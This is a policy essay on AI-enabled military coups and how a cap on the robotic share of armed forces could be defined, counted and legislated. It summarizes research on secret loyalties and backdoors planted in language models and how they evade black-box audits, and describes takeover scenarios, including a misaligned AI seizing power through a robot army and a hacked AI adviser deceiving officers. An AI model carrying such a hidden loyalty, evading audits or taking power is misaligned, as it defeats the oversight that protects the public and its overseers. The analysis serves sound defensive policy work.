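A secret loyalty could give control of military robots to someone outside the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to attempt this, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also try. Engineers who notice something wrong can object or report it, but an executive who had replaced them with AI systems loyal to the company's leadership would not face that obstacle.

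The plotter could compromise a weapon without tampering with it directly. AI companies increasingly use their models to develop new ones, so a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty to its successors. Defence contractors might eventually use one of these successors to design military robots. The armed forces would inspect the robots before buying them, but perhaps years after the plotter planted the loyalty in the original model.

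Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no weapons company that had staged a coup with its own products. Such a coup would require soldiers to operate the weapons, and several suppliers would have to conspire. Fully autonomous robots would remove the need for those soldiers, and conspiring would be easier if one to three companies came to supply all the most capable AI.

For this to work, the loyalty would have to survive later training, escape detection and take effect at the right moment. Researchers have begun to test parts of this by planting hidden objectives in AI models and then trying to find them.

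### Experiments on hidden objectives

In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The company had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the software that scores an AI's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). According to Davidson and colleagues, the teams with access to the training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. They report four successful teams, but if only four took part, the number was presumably three.

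Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to one politician in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters). When a user expressed extreme views that could benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Each size showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of 200 test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

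Lamerton and Roger then tried five auditing techniques that rely only on what a model writes, such as asking it directly about its loyalties or beginning its answer for it. They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model. None worked when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, even if the auditor also knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of attempts on the three main models, and the other techniques succeeded in 0 to 13 percent. Because the samples are small, a technique that failed all 30 times could still have a true success rate of about 11 percent.

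An automated auditor that was told who the politician was and what triggered the loyalty did better, drawing out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its 20 conversations with each of the three models. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70 percent of conversations before anyone had planted a loyalty in it, so the behaviour alone was weak evidence of tampering.

Inspecting the training data gave better results. The researchers mixed planted conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, trained a model on each mixture, and had another AI rate 100 conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were.

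| Planted share of the training data | How often the trained model showed the loyalty | Planted conversations among those rated most concerning |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations respectively, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them. But an inspector who finds one has reason to look for the rest. The method requires access to the data, which outside auditors often lack, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could use training data that looks innocent. They did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, but they cite earlier research in which simple versions detected other kinds of planted behaviour.

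These models are a long way from a robot army. They wrote text, and their loyalty only meant encouraging a user under one kind of condition. They did not control machines, plan ahead or pass the loyalty to a successor. Even this narrow loyalty took about 60,000 training examples, while a fixed reply to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000. When the models trained on mixed data went through automated audits, the loyalty appeared in no more than 3 of 100 conversations with any model. A plotter would need machines in the field to behave far more reliably, probably even after others had retrained them.

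A commercial AI model has already shown undisclosed deference to one person. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) recounts that in July 2025 users found xAI's model Grok 4 consulting Elon Musk's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk founded, acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. The behaviour was easy to notice, unlike the loyalties the paper warns about.

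### Hacking robotic units

An attacker could try to take over robots even if they had a sound command structure and no hidden loyalty. The attacker might be a foreign state, an AI company's executive or an official with exclusive access to advanced hacking tools. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a president whose programme the legislature opposes uses such tools against his own army. He disables some robotic units and uses the others to impose martial law.

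Soldiers who receive a forged order from a hacker can telephone someone to check it, and they can refuse even a genuine order, whereas a compromised robot would do neither. To stage a coup, the hacker would still have to seize or disable many robots at almost the same time, before their owners could repair them or other forces could intervene. Militaries already have serious weaknesses in their computer security, but their current machines are too few and too dependent on people for a hacker to stage a coup with them.

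A cap on the share of robots would limit how many machines an intruder could take over, and it would keep human units available to resist. It would not make the permitted machines more secure. An army with a few robots that all ran the same software could be easier to take over than one with more robots of several independent designs.

### Takeovers that need no robots in the army

The fourth military path is a rapid, secret build-up of weapons. A head of state or senior officer could misuse procurement to create a personal guard of machines. The head of an AI company could build a large network of automated factories for ordinary business, then switch it to making weapons if the government tried to break up the company. Neither build-up would depend on robots in the regular armed forces.

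Private armies have been hard to hide because building them takes many workers a long time, and any of those workers can expose the plan. If AI designed the weapons and robots made them, few people would be able to expose the plan, and there would be less time to discover it. Davidson and colleagues think a single AI project might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

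This path relies most on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. Davidson conceded in the interview that the case for it depends on believing the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI. Factories also need land, power, materials and machine tools, which outsiders may notice. The plotters would still have to defeat or intimidate an army that had not joined them.

A cap on the army's robotic share would not cover a company's hidden drones, and it would cover a president's personal guard only if the law treated the guard as part of the armed forces. The cap might make a takeover by such a company or guard slightly easier, since the regular army would have fewer machines to respond with.

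AI could also help soldiers carry out an ordinary coup. According to Kwon and colleagues, leading AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting. Davidson and colleagues imagine plotters hacking a single AI adviser that officers rely on for strategy, so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An adviser that officers trusted could spread this bluff faster than a captured radio station could, and a limit on robots would not prevent it.

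### If the AI has goals of its own

Robotic forces could also let a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, take power. Davidson told AXRP that a president would be unwise to give a robot army to an AI he knew was misaligned. The president might still do so if he wrongly believed the AI was loyal to him. He could then stage a successful coup and later lose control to the AI that carried it out. Better methods of making AI obey would therefore affect who ended up in charge, but would not remove the danger of a coup. A cap would limit the machines available to the president or the AI, although a capable AI might find ways to take power without robots.

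### Objections and reassessments

One objection to the analysis is that it builds one speculation on another: superhuman AI, machines that can fully replace soldiers, and people willing to use them for a coup. Davidson and colleagues accept that the timing is uncertain and make no claim about how many people would try to seize power. They argue that such AI is probable enough, and a successful coup harmful enough, to justify preparing early. This is a reasonable case for precautions, but they give no probability to weigh against the military disadvantages of a cap. Their argument is also more persuasive for robots that obey a president than for drones that a company builds in secret.

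Armed forces inspect weapons carefully and will be cautious about accepting robots that could overthrow the government. That caution may not survive a war or an arms race, when commanders might see hasty deployment as the smaller risk. A popular leader could also push through a biased command structure despite public objections. If only the company that supplied the AI had the expertise to check it for secret loyalties, the government might have to rely on that company.

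Armed forces also buy many systems from different suppliers, which should make it hard to corrupt or hack enough of them at once. But this variety may be superficial, because several contractors could use the same AI to design their products, which would then share the same flaws or hidden loyalties. Whether this happens depends mainly on how concentrated the AI industry becomes.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is more optimistic about defence, arguing that secret loyalties are easier to guard against than misalignment because someone has to plant them. That person must give instructions, which others can monitor, and is unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so models from different companies can check one another. Auditors can also test for loyalty to particular people. Banerjee estimates that about 25 people should be high priorities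 for these tests, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes all technical insiders who could tamper with training.

Lamerton and Roger's experiment makes that last advantage look smaller. Auditors who knew the right name but not what triggered the loyalty detected it at most 17 percent of the time. Testing 25 people under 100 possible conditions, 20 times per combination, would take 50,000 conversations. A defence ministry could probably run that many, but its list would still have to include the right condition. Banerjee himself thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable model for cross-checking.

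The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, however, reports findings that attackers may have significant advantages, because they can use documents on the internet to plant hidden behaviour that developers have great difficulty detecting. A 2026 forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, argues that a model like Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly, makes some coups more plausible by reducing the number of people needed for targeted disruption. The argument concerns hacking more than robots, and its author presents it as a first attempt open to criticism.

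Banerjee also thinks secret loyalties could become catastrophic once AI can develop its own successors, which he expects within a few years. He expects meaningful control of robots to come later, possibly much later. If he is right, the AI that an army uses to build its first robotic combat units could already have a hidden loyalty. A share cap would limit how many machines had that loyalty, but someone would have to find it before the army bought any of them.

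## How a cap would be defined and counted

Nobody appears to have published a numerical cap on the robotic share of armed forces. Milley's figure of one third is a forecast and the British army's 20-40-40 mix is a plan for buying equipment, so neither would stop a government from going further. The closest proposals would limit how much autonomous force one person can control, but they don't specify the amount.

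Davidson and colleagues recommend the principle that "no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup." They do not say how many systems would be enough, and they say they are significantly uncertain about which rules would work best. A later list from the same institute, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, includes "limiting the amount of autonomous force any one human can command" among rules that could make these weapons harder to use against domestic opponents. It also suggests geofencing, technical barriers that stop a machine from operating in certain places. Forethought prefers safeguards that do not significantly weaken the armed forces, because protecting democracy is pointless if the democracy loses to a foreign rival. A cap on the whole force would be hard to reconcile with that preference, which may be why the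 list does not include one.

Legislators have focused on how commanders use autonomous weapons. The Senate's draft defence bill would require "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). An army could meet that requirement with any number of robots.

A limit on each commander works only if the machines obey the chain of command. A share cap would help even if they didn't, but its drafters would have no model text to copy.

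### When a unit counts as robotic

The US Army's plans for crewed and uncrewed teams suggest that many future units will mix soldiers and machines. If a rule treated a unit as robotic once machines carried more than half of its weapons, an infantry company with a few hundred small attack drones would count as robotic even if a soldier had to launch and steer each drone.

A rule closer to the purpose of a cap would count a unit as robotic if it could still carry out an attack when all its own soldiers refused to take part. A warship with a Phalanx gun would then count as human, while a battalion of self-targeting vehicles with 200 mechanics would count as robotic if it could fight for a day or two without them. The law would have to specify that period, since every machine eventually needs fuel and repairs.

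Supervised swarms are harder to classify. An operator might approve each shot, approve a list of targets, or approve a whole mission and keep the power to stop it. A government could describe any of these as human control. A plotter cares about how many people have to cooperate to produce a given amount of force, and would need to persuade only one person if a single operator controlled 500 drones. A rule could therefore classify a unit as autonomous if it has fewer than, say, one operator for every five machines.

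Forethought expects that general-purpose AI could eventually command entire battalions of human soldiers. These battalions would not count as robotic combat units, because the soldiers could still refuse an order, so a share cap would not apply to them.

### Conversion by software

Remotely operated units are the largest loophole. Slashdot's *Are We Headed to a Future With Autonomous Robot Soldiers?* quotes Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons at the Defense Department, as telling CBS that "all it takes is a few lines of code" to take the human out of the loop. He was talking about technology already on the market. His remark is about how easily a programmer can remove the human decision and is little evidence of how well the machine would fight afterward, though a plotter who wants to frighten a legislature needs less precision than an army at war.

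If the law counted only units that were autonomous on the day of the count, a government could keep a large remotely operated force without exceeding the cap, then convert it to autonomous operation when it chose. This would be a breakout, a rapid move past an agreed limit before others can respond. Treaty drafters worry about breakout by a foreign rival, but here the country's own legislators, judges and soldiers would need time to respond.

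The law could instead count every unit that its owner could make autonomous within, for example, 30 days. That would close the loophole, but it would also give armies less reason to keep pilots, who might refuse orders, because keeping them would no longer help an army stay under the cap.

A cap could also exempt remotely operated machines that lack the hardware for autonomy. This might be a weak safeguard, because the necessary computer can be small and cheap. Investigators reportedly found a commercial one in the Zaporizhzhia drone, and a technician could add something similar to many machines. Exempting a unit only if each of its machines would need a physical modification to become autonomous would at least slow conversion and make it visible to the people doing the work.

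### The same army counted four ways

Take an imaginary army of 100 battalions, of which 65 are human, 15 remotely operated and 20 autonomous. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that each of the 80 battalions with human fighters or pilots has 600 people. Each autonomous battalion has 1,000 machines and 100 technicians, took the place of a 600-person battalion, and has three times the combat power of any other. The army's robotic share then depends on what the law counts:

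| What the law counts | Calculation | Robotic share |
|---|---|---|
| Battalions | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Combat power | 60 of 140 | 43% |
| Autonomous machines among machines and people | 20,000 of 70,000 | 29% |
| Soldiers replaced | 10,000 of 60,000 | 17% |

A 25 percent cap would allow this army if the share were counted by battalions or soldiers replaced, but not if it were counted by combat power or machines. A software update that made the 15 remotely operated battalions autonomous would raise the share by battalions from 20 to 35 percent. The share by combat power would rise to 54 percent, even if the converted battalions fought no better than before.

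Battalions are easy to count, but governments decide how big they are. If the army merged its 20 autonomous battalions into 10 larger ones, the robotic share would fall to 11 percent (10 of 90) with no change in the number of machines. The law would have to define a standard battalion size and also cover machines that belong to no unit. Otherwise, an army could store 100,000 autonomous drones in containers and report that it had no robotic battalions.

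A count of machines would include the drones in containers, but it would treat a $3,000 drone and a self-driving tank as equal. An army could comply by buying fewer, larger robots, which might be more useful for surrounding a parliament. Single-use drones are closer to ammunition than to soldiers, so the count would drop after every battle and rise after every delivery.

Combat power is the measure closest to what military planners care about, but it has no agreed unit. A battalion's power depends on the enemy, the terrain and its supplies, so a ministry could justify a wide range of figures and would have good reasons to keep its calculations secret. Combat power also doesn't measure the kind of power the cap is meant to limit, since a missile battery may be worth several infantry battalions against a foreign army but be useless for arresting ministers.

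Counting the soldiers replaced by robots follows the argument for a cap most directly, because it measures how many soldiers who might refuse orders the army has lost. Officials can compare a converted infantry battalion with its old staffing, but for a swarm that does something no human unit ever did, they would have to estimate how many soldiers the task would have required. A sensible law might make the army pass two tests, one based on battalions of a standard size and one based on soldiers replaced. An army that merged battalions to pass the first test would still have to pass the second, and an army that underestimated how many soldiers its swarms replaced would still have to pass the first.

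### A minimum for the rest of the force

A share cap also sets a minimum size for the part of the force that is not robotic. Let *R* be the number of autonomous battalions, *H* the number of all other battalions, and *c* the cap. The rule is

*R* / (*R* + *H*) ≤ *c*.

Multiplying both sides by (*R* + *H*) gives *R* ≤ *cR* + *cH*. Moving the *R* terms to one side gives *R*(1 − *c*) ≤ *cH*, and therefore

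*H* ≥ *R*(1 − *c*) / *c*.

With 20 autonomous battalions and a cap of 25 percent, the army needs at least 20 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 60 other battalions. It has 80, so it complies. After the software update it would have 35 autonomous battalions and only 65 others, when it would need 105. The minimum climbs quickly as the cap gets stricter:

| Cap | Other battalions needed for each autonomous one | Needed for 20 autonomous battalions |
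|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 |
| 25% | 3 | 60 |
| 20% | 4 | 80 |
| 10% | 9 | 180 |

A country could therefore break the law without adding any robots. If the example army disbanded 40 human battalions after a war, its robotic share would rise from 20 to 33 percent. If it lost 30 human battalions in combat, the cap would allow only 16 autonomous battalions alongside the remaining 50, and the army would have to withdraw four from the front when it most needed them. The rule would most restrict countries that want robots because they cannot find enough recruits.

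Supporters of a cap may consider this minimum its most useful feature. A government that wanted more robots would also have to recruit more people, so it could not replace all its soldiers with machines. Opponents would call the minimum an expensive way to keep soldiers the army does not need.

### Which forces belong in the total

Adding human units to the total lowers the robotic share, so a government near its limit would have a reason to count as many as possible. If the example army included 50 reserve battalions, its robotic share would fall from 20 to 13 percent. But neither reservists who need three weeks to assemble nor the crew of a submarine on patrol could resist a takeover that lasts one night. A strict rule would limit the human count to units that can reach the main centres of government within a day or two.

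A cap would have to cover police, intelligence agencies and border guards as well as the army, because a cap on the army alone would allow a robotic police force. It would also have to apply to each force separately, in addition to the national total. Otherwise, a country with 100 battalions, 20 of them autonomous, could put all 20 in a presidential guard, making the guard entirely robotic while the national share stayed at 20 percent.

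An army could get around the cap by hiring a contractor that owns the robots, stations them at a military base and sells their services by the hour. The law should therefore count armed robots by who can direct them, whoever owns them. Forces under independent authorities, such as the National Guard units that American governors command in peacetime, should count for more on the human side because a president cannot silence them as easily as regular troops. But the president can take most Guard units into federal service, so the law could not assume they would stay independent in a crisis.

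### Who certifies the count and whether war suspends it

The defence ministry knows what the armed forces own, but it answers to the person the cap is partly meant to restrain. A legislature could require a senior officer to certify the count each year under threat of prosecution and give independent auditors access to the records. A step in this direction would be to strengthen the ability of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to audit AI in national security, as Forethought has proposed. Auditors would need to read software as well as count vehicles, since an autonomous battalion and a remotely operated one may look identical from outside. Inspection is hard even between friendly branches of one government, and would be harder between states.

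An annual count also comes too late to prevent a government from making its drones autonomous. The government could pass inspection in January, update the drones in February and attempt a takeover in March. Requiring certification before any update that removes operators would be safer, because the armed forces would have to ask permission instead of reporting a breach afterward. The law would also need an automatic consequence for a missed or failed certificate, such as a stop on spending for new robots. Otherwise the legislature would have to win a majority against the government each time.

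War makes a cap harder to define. A government under attack might ignore a cap that had no wartime exception. But if the exception were loose, a leader could lift the cap by declaring an emergency. President Yoon of South Korea, for example, declared martial law in 2024 and tried to use it against the National Assembly. A cap gives little protection against an executive coup if the person who commands the robots can also suspend it.

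A narrower exception would let the legislature suspend the cap by a two-thirds vote for 90 days at a time. The extra units could operate only abroad or in a defined combat zone. This geographic condition would be hard to apply in a country fighting on its own territory, such as Ukraine, because the combat zone would include part of the home country. The law would also have to specify what happens when the war ends. By then the army would own more robots and would want to send its soldiers home, so its robotic share could peak just as the emergency ended. A fixed date for retiring surplus robots would deal with this, unless a victorious leader persuaded the legislature to drop it.

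### What threshold would prevent a coup

No percentage cap can guarantee that a coup will fail, because the first moves need so few fighters. Sixty soldiers were enough to take power in Dahomey in 1967, and that is about 0.1 percent of the example army of 50,000 people. A cap low enough to rule out a takeover by so small a force would amount to a ban.

A fairly small number of robots could also do the job. In an April 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson guessed, without giving a calculation, that "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones" could seize key targets and intimidate key people. He assumed that the AI would also be very good at political strategy, including building alliances and making its side look stronger than it was. 10,000 is about 3 percent of the roughly 340,000 small drones that the Pentagon set out to buy over two years. Most of those drones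 need pilots, so the comparison shows only that the number is small compared with what a large country buys.

A share cap could make more difference in the hours and days after the first moves, when the rest of the army decides whether to resist. Suppose that a plotter controls all *R* robotic units, that each has *m* times the combat power of a human unit, and that a fraction *q* of the *H* human units resists while the others stand aside. The resisters can at least match the robots if *qH* ≥ *mR*. Rearranging this gives the highest robotic share at which they can do so:

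*R* / (*R* + *H*) ≤ *q* / (*q* + *m*).

| Human units that resist | Power of a robotic unit compared with a human one | Highest share the resisters can match |
|---|---|---|
| All | Equal | 50% |
| Half | Equal | 33% |
| Half | Three times | 14% |
| One tenth | Three times | 3% |

Under a cap of 25 percent, if robotic and human units were equally strong, a third of the human units would have to resist to match the robots' strength. If each robotic unit were three times as strong as a human unit, every human unit would have to resist. A fixed percentage would therefore protect less as the machines improved, so a law that set one would need regular review.

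The formula assumes that the stronger side wins, a view Singh rejected, arguing that the outcome depends on what officers expect of one another. If the robots look unbeatable, fewer officers will resist, so *q* falls as *m* rises and the true safe share could be lower than the table suggests. On the other hand, a plotter might control only some of the robots. If two thirds of them did nothing, three-to-one superiority would average out to parity across the whole robotic force. The calculation can't identify the right cap, but it shows that any number depends on guesses about how soldiers will behave. Those guesses may be the main point of disagreement between supporters of a 10 percent cap and supporters of a 30 percent cap.

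### Absolute ceilings

An absolute ceiling limits the number of robots a plotter could control, however large the army becomes, while a share cap lets that number grow with the army. If the example army doubled in size and kept the same proportions, it would have 40 autonomous battalions instead of 20 and still comply with a 25 percent cap. More human battalions would be available to resist, but the force that could make the first moves would have doubled.

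A ceiling on the number of autonomous battalions would not limit their share of the army. Under a ceiling of 20, a government could keep 20 autonomous battalions and cut its other battalions from 80 to 10, so that robots made up two thirds of the army. Combining the ceiling with a cap on the share would limit both.

Choosing the number is no easier. A ceiling below Davidson's 10,000 drones would rule out most of what the Pentagon already wants to buy, if the drones became autonomous. In a country with an army of 8,000, the same ceiling would permit more machines than soldiers. As with a share cap, a number that was safe when the machines were crude might be too high ten years later.

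### A limit per commander

There has always been a limit to how much force one person can direct in detail. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that it would be totally impractical for one commander to give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Human armies have layers of officers because people can keep track of only so many others, and someone at each layer can refuse an order. Robots in a swarm could coordinate their own movements, Scharre said, so they may not need those layers.

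A legal limit on how many autonomous units each commander could direct would restore the layers of human command. Davidson and colleagues suggest assigning small groups of autonomous weapons to lower-level officers, so that a general could use many of them only through human subordinates. If no officer in the example army could direct more than two autonomous battalions, a plotter who wanted all 20 would need ten officers. If each independently had an even chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agreed would be about one in a thousand. The plotter's real odds would be better, because officers in a coup do not decide independently and the plotter might need only some of the ten.

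This rule addresses the danger more directly than a share cap and sacrifices less military strength, because the army can own as many robots as its officers can command. Its effect depends on what counts as directing. A head of state has authority over all ten officers, so the rule has to bar the president from sending orders straight to the machines. It also has to cover technicians who can update every battalion's software at once, since one person with that access could bypass all the officers. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be compatible with such a limit if its new four-star officer only bought robots and trained units, but probably not if that officer also commanded them in the field.

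### A limit near the capital

Coups focus on a few buildings, so limiting where robots may be could matter more than limiting how many there are. Forethought mentions geofencing but doesn't give a distance. An exclusion zone around those buildings would give people time to respond. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs three hours to cover 300 kilometres, and lawmakers in Seoul voted down martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. Ground robots would take longer unless someone flew them in.

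Such a zone would weaken some countries' defences. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from North Korea, so a 300-kilometre zone around it would cover most of South Korea and keep robots away from the border they were meant to defend. Many capitals also need air defences that can fire without waiting for a person. The law could exempt weapons that can hit only aircraft and missiles, but a president under threat might be tempted to claim the exemption for other weapons.

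A geofence is only as reliable as the people who control its software. An intruder or supplier who could take over the robots could probably also remove the geofence, and a plotter might interfere with the satellite signals the robots use to locate themselves. Keeping the robots far away is more reliable, because moving thousands of them takes time and other people can see it happening.

Davidson and colleagues consider a related rule about use, which they describe as more speculative. Fully autonomous weapons could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but never against the country's own citizens, so only human soldiers could respond to a domestic rebellion. The rule would cover every city instead of just the capital, but a leader could falsely label protesters as foreign agents, and the machines would have to distinguish the two.

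### Civilian robots

All of these rules count military machines, but a country may one day have far more civilian ones. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) argues that an economy run by robots would need millions or tens of millions of them, and that a warehouse robot could move to security or combat support after a software update and a change of equipment. It compares this to American car plants switching to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. Arming one in a thousand robots from a fleet of 10 million would produce 10,000 armed machines, which equals Davidson's guess for a coup, although a warehouse robot would be a poor substitute for an attack drone.

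RethinkX writes that the robot workforce could change roles "in an afternoon", but later concedes that combat would still require weapons, hardening and secure command. Robot dogs are the best examples of this. The US Marine Corps has tested some with remote weapon systems and an anti-tank rocket launcher, and the Chinese army showed one with a rifle at an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. Several armies have modified commercial models from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, which says it did not authorise this. In all these cases an army fitted weapons to machines it had chosen for the purpose, and nobody has turned a working civilian fleet into a fighting force.

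RAND, an American policy research organisation, raises the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI systems, but expects robots' benefits to outweigh their risks in most contexts. It also says that existing security practices for such machines could reduce the danger if owners applied them properly.

A share cap cannot simply count civilian robots as part of the armed forces. If 10 million of them were included, the robotic share of any army would be close to 100 percent, and the government could lower it only by shutting down part of the economy. Excluding them altogether would create an obvious loophole. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company with a powerful ally in government could insist that its products were "just general purpose robots", and that it might be unclear how easily the company could repurpose them or what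 the law required.

He and his co-authors would judge machines by what they could do, whatever their official purpose. They would apply military-style safeguards to any group of robots that someone could quickly turn into a force capable of a coup, and would supervise factories that could quickly and discreetly switch to making weapons. For a cap, this suggests counting a civilian fleet only if one person or company can update all of it remotely and the weapons to arm it are within reach. Ten thousand identical security robots under one company's control and parked beside an armoury would therefore count, while a million household robots from twenty manufacturers, with no weapons nearby, would not.

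## What national law limits today

No country appears to have a law that caps the robotic share of its armed forces. The closest national rules either restrict how commanders use autonomous weapons or set how many people, ships or aircraft a force has. The United States has detailed rules of both kinds, and Congress spent much of 2026 working on rules for the use of autonomous weapons.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

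The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who has explained that a person need not control the weapon by hand. Someone has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A commander who released a thousand approved drones with one order could therefore comply.

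Senior officials normally have to approve a new autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree to it. Before deployment, the same officials review it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive exempts some weapons from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship, such as the Phalanx. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review, but not the separate check that the weapon is lawful.

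Congress has mostly demanded information about the directive instead of changing it. Since fiscal 2024, the Pentagon has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though commanders could use the weapon before the notice arrives.

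The review covers a type of weapon, so once officials approve a drone, the directive does not limit how many the army buys or how many one commander directs. The annual reports could still help anyone drafting a cap, because they should show Congress which weapons in service the Pentagon regards as autonomous.

The directive is also easy to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to produce an updated version within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 version appears to be the latest published. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, told the journal that the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress.

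Other Pentagon policy has meanwhile moved toward more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. According to the doctrine, there will be systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

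### The bills of 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) attributes the bills that followed to growing unease over the administration's changes to military AI policy. American forces had also used AI extensively to find targets in the war with Iran.

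Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the first bill in March, and most of the others came in early June. All but one of the sponsors were Democrats.

| Sponsors | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Slotkin | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision |
| Gillibrand | No fully autonomous weapons in service unless Congress votes to approve them |
| Schiff | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
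| Kelly (Senate) and Subramanyam (House) | Design, testing and training that preserve "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Reed and Coons | Certification and testing of autonomous weapons, with reviews based on risk |
| Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs and Foushee (House) | Human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for intentionally lethal uses |

*AI Guardrails Act*, a summary of Senator Slotkin's bill from her office, urges the armed forces to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". The bill would bar the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, to conduct domestic mass surveillance, or to kill autonomously without human involvement. The defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous killing in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than trained humans. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, said in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes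 on military AI* that the bill left the word "appropriate" undefined, a loophole likely to make it meaningless. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the exceptions very strict but conceded that a determined Pentagon would always find a way around Congress.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would come closest to controlling the size of a robotic force. It would require the defence secretary to ask Congress for a joint resolution before using or fielding fully autonomous weapons. Congress could refuse, or presumably approve a weapon only up to a stated number. But the bill exempts weapons for defensive purposes, and a government could describe most of an army as defensive.

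Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would give the defence secretary 90 days to issue rules for a clear chain of command over each system it covers. This would help investigators establish who was responsible for an attack, but the bill would not limit how many weapons one person could direct.

The only bipartisan bill on the list is the U.S. House's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, introduced on 16 July 2026. It exempts missile defence, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reported, and for its first five years would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that did not use AI. The wording Axios quotes lists oversight, approval and a human in the loop as alternatives, so a commander who only watched the machines could argue that watching counted as oversight and met the requirement.

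### What the defence bill would require

Congress sets defence policy through a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year, so senators tried to add their proposals to the act for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the act in June. According to Liang, the text on autonomous weapons largely follows the bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and takes substantial portions from the one by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam.

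Section 1647 of the Senate version would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) gives the definition: a commander or operator must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", make sure it complies with US and international law, and understand the context in which it operates. The Pentagon would also sort weapons into two tiers of risk, with a required level of human judgment for each. Section 1653 would require it to issue rules keeping the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

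The bill would also forbid autonomous lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as Bloomberg Law quotes it. Just Security considers this stronger than Slotkin's version because the secretary could not waive it. Liang adds that the bill makes the directive's vague phrase more specific by requiring weapons to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and to keep records of how they selected targets.

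These rules could prevent many wartime mistakes, but they would do little against a coup. The definition treats supervising, intervening and terminating as alternatives, so one officer with a video feed and a way to stop a swarm might satisfy that part of it. The bill aims to keep a human responsible for every use of force, but in a coup that human would be the plotter. If a president gave the order, the clear chain of command would lead back to the president. The requirement to comply with US law would forbid a coup, but the plotter might also be the person who decides what the law allows.

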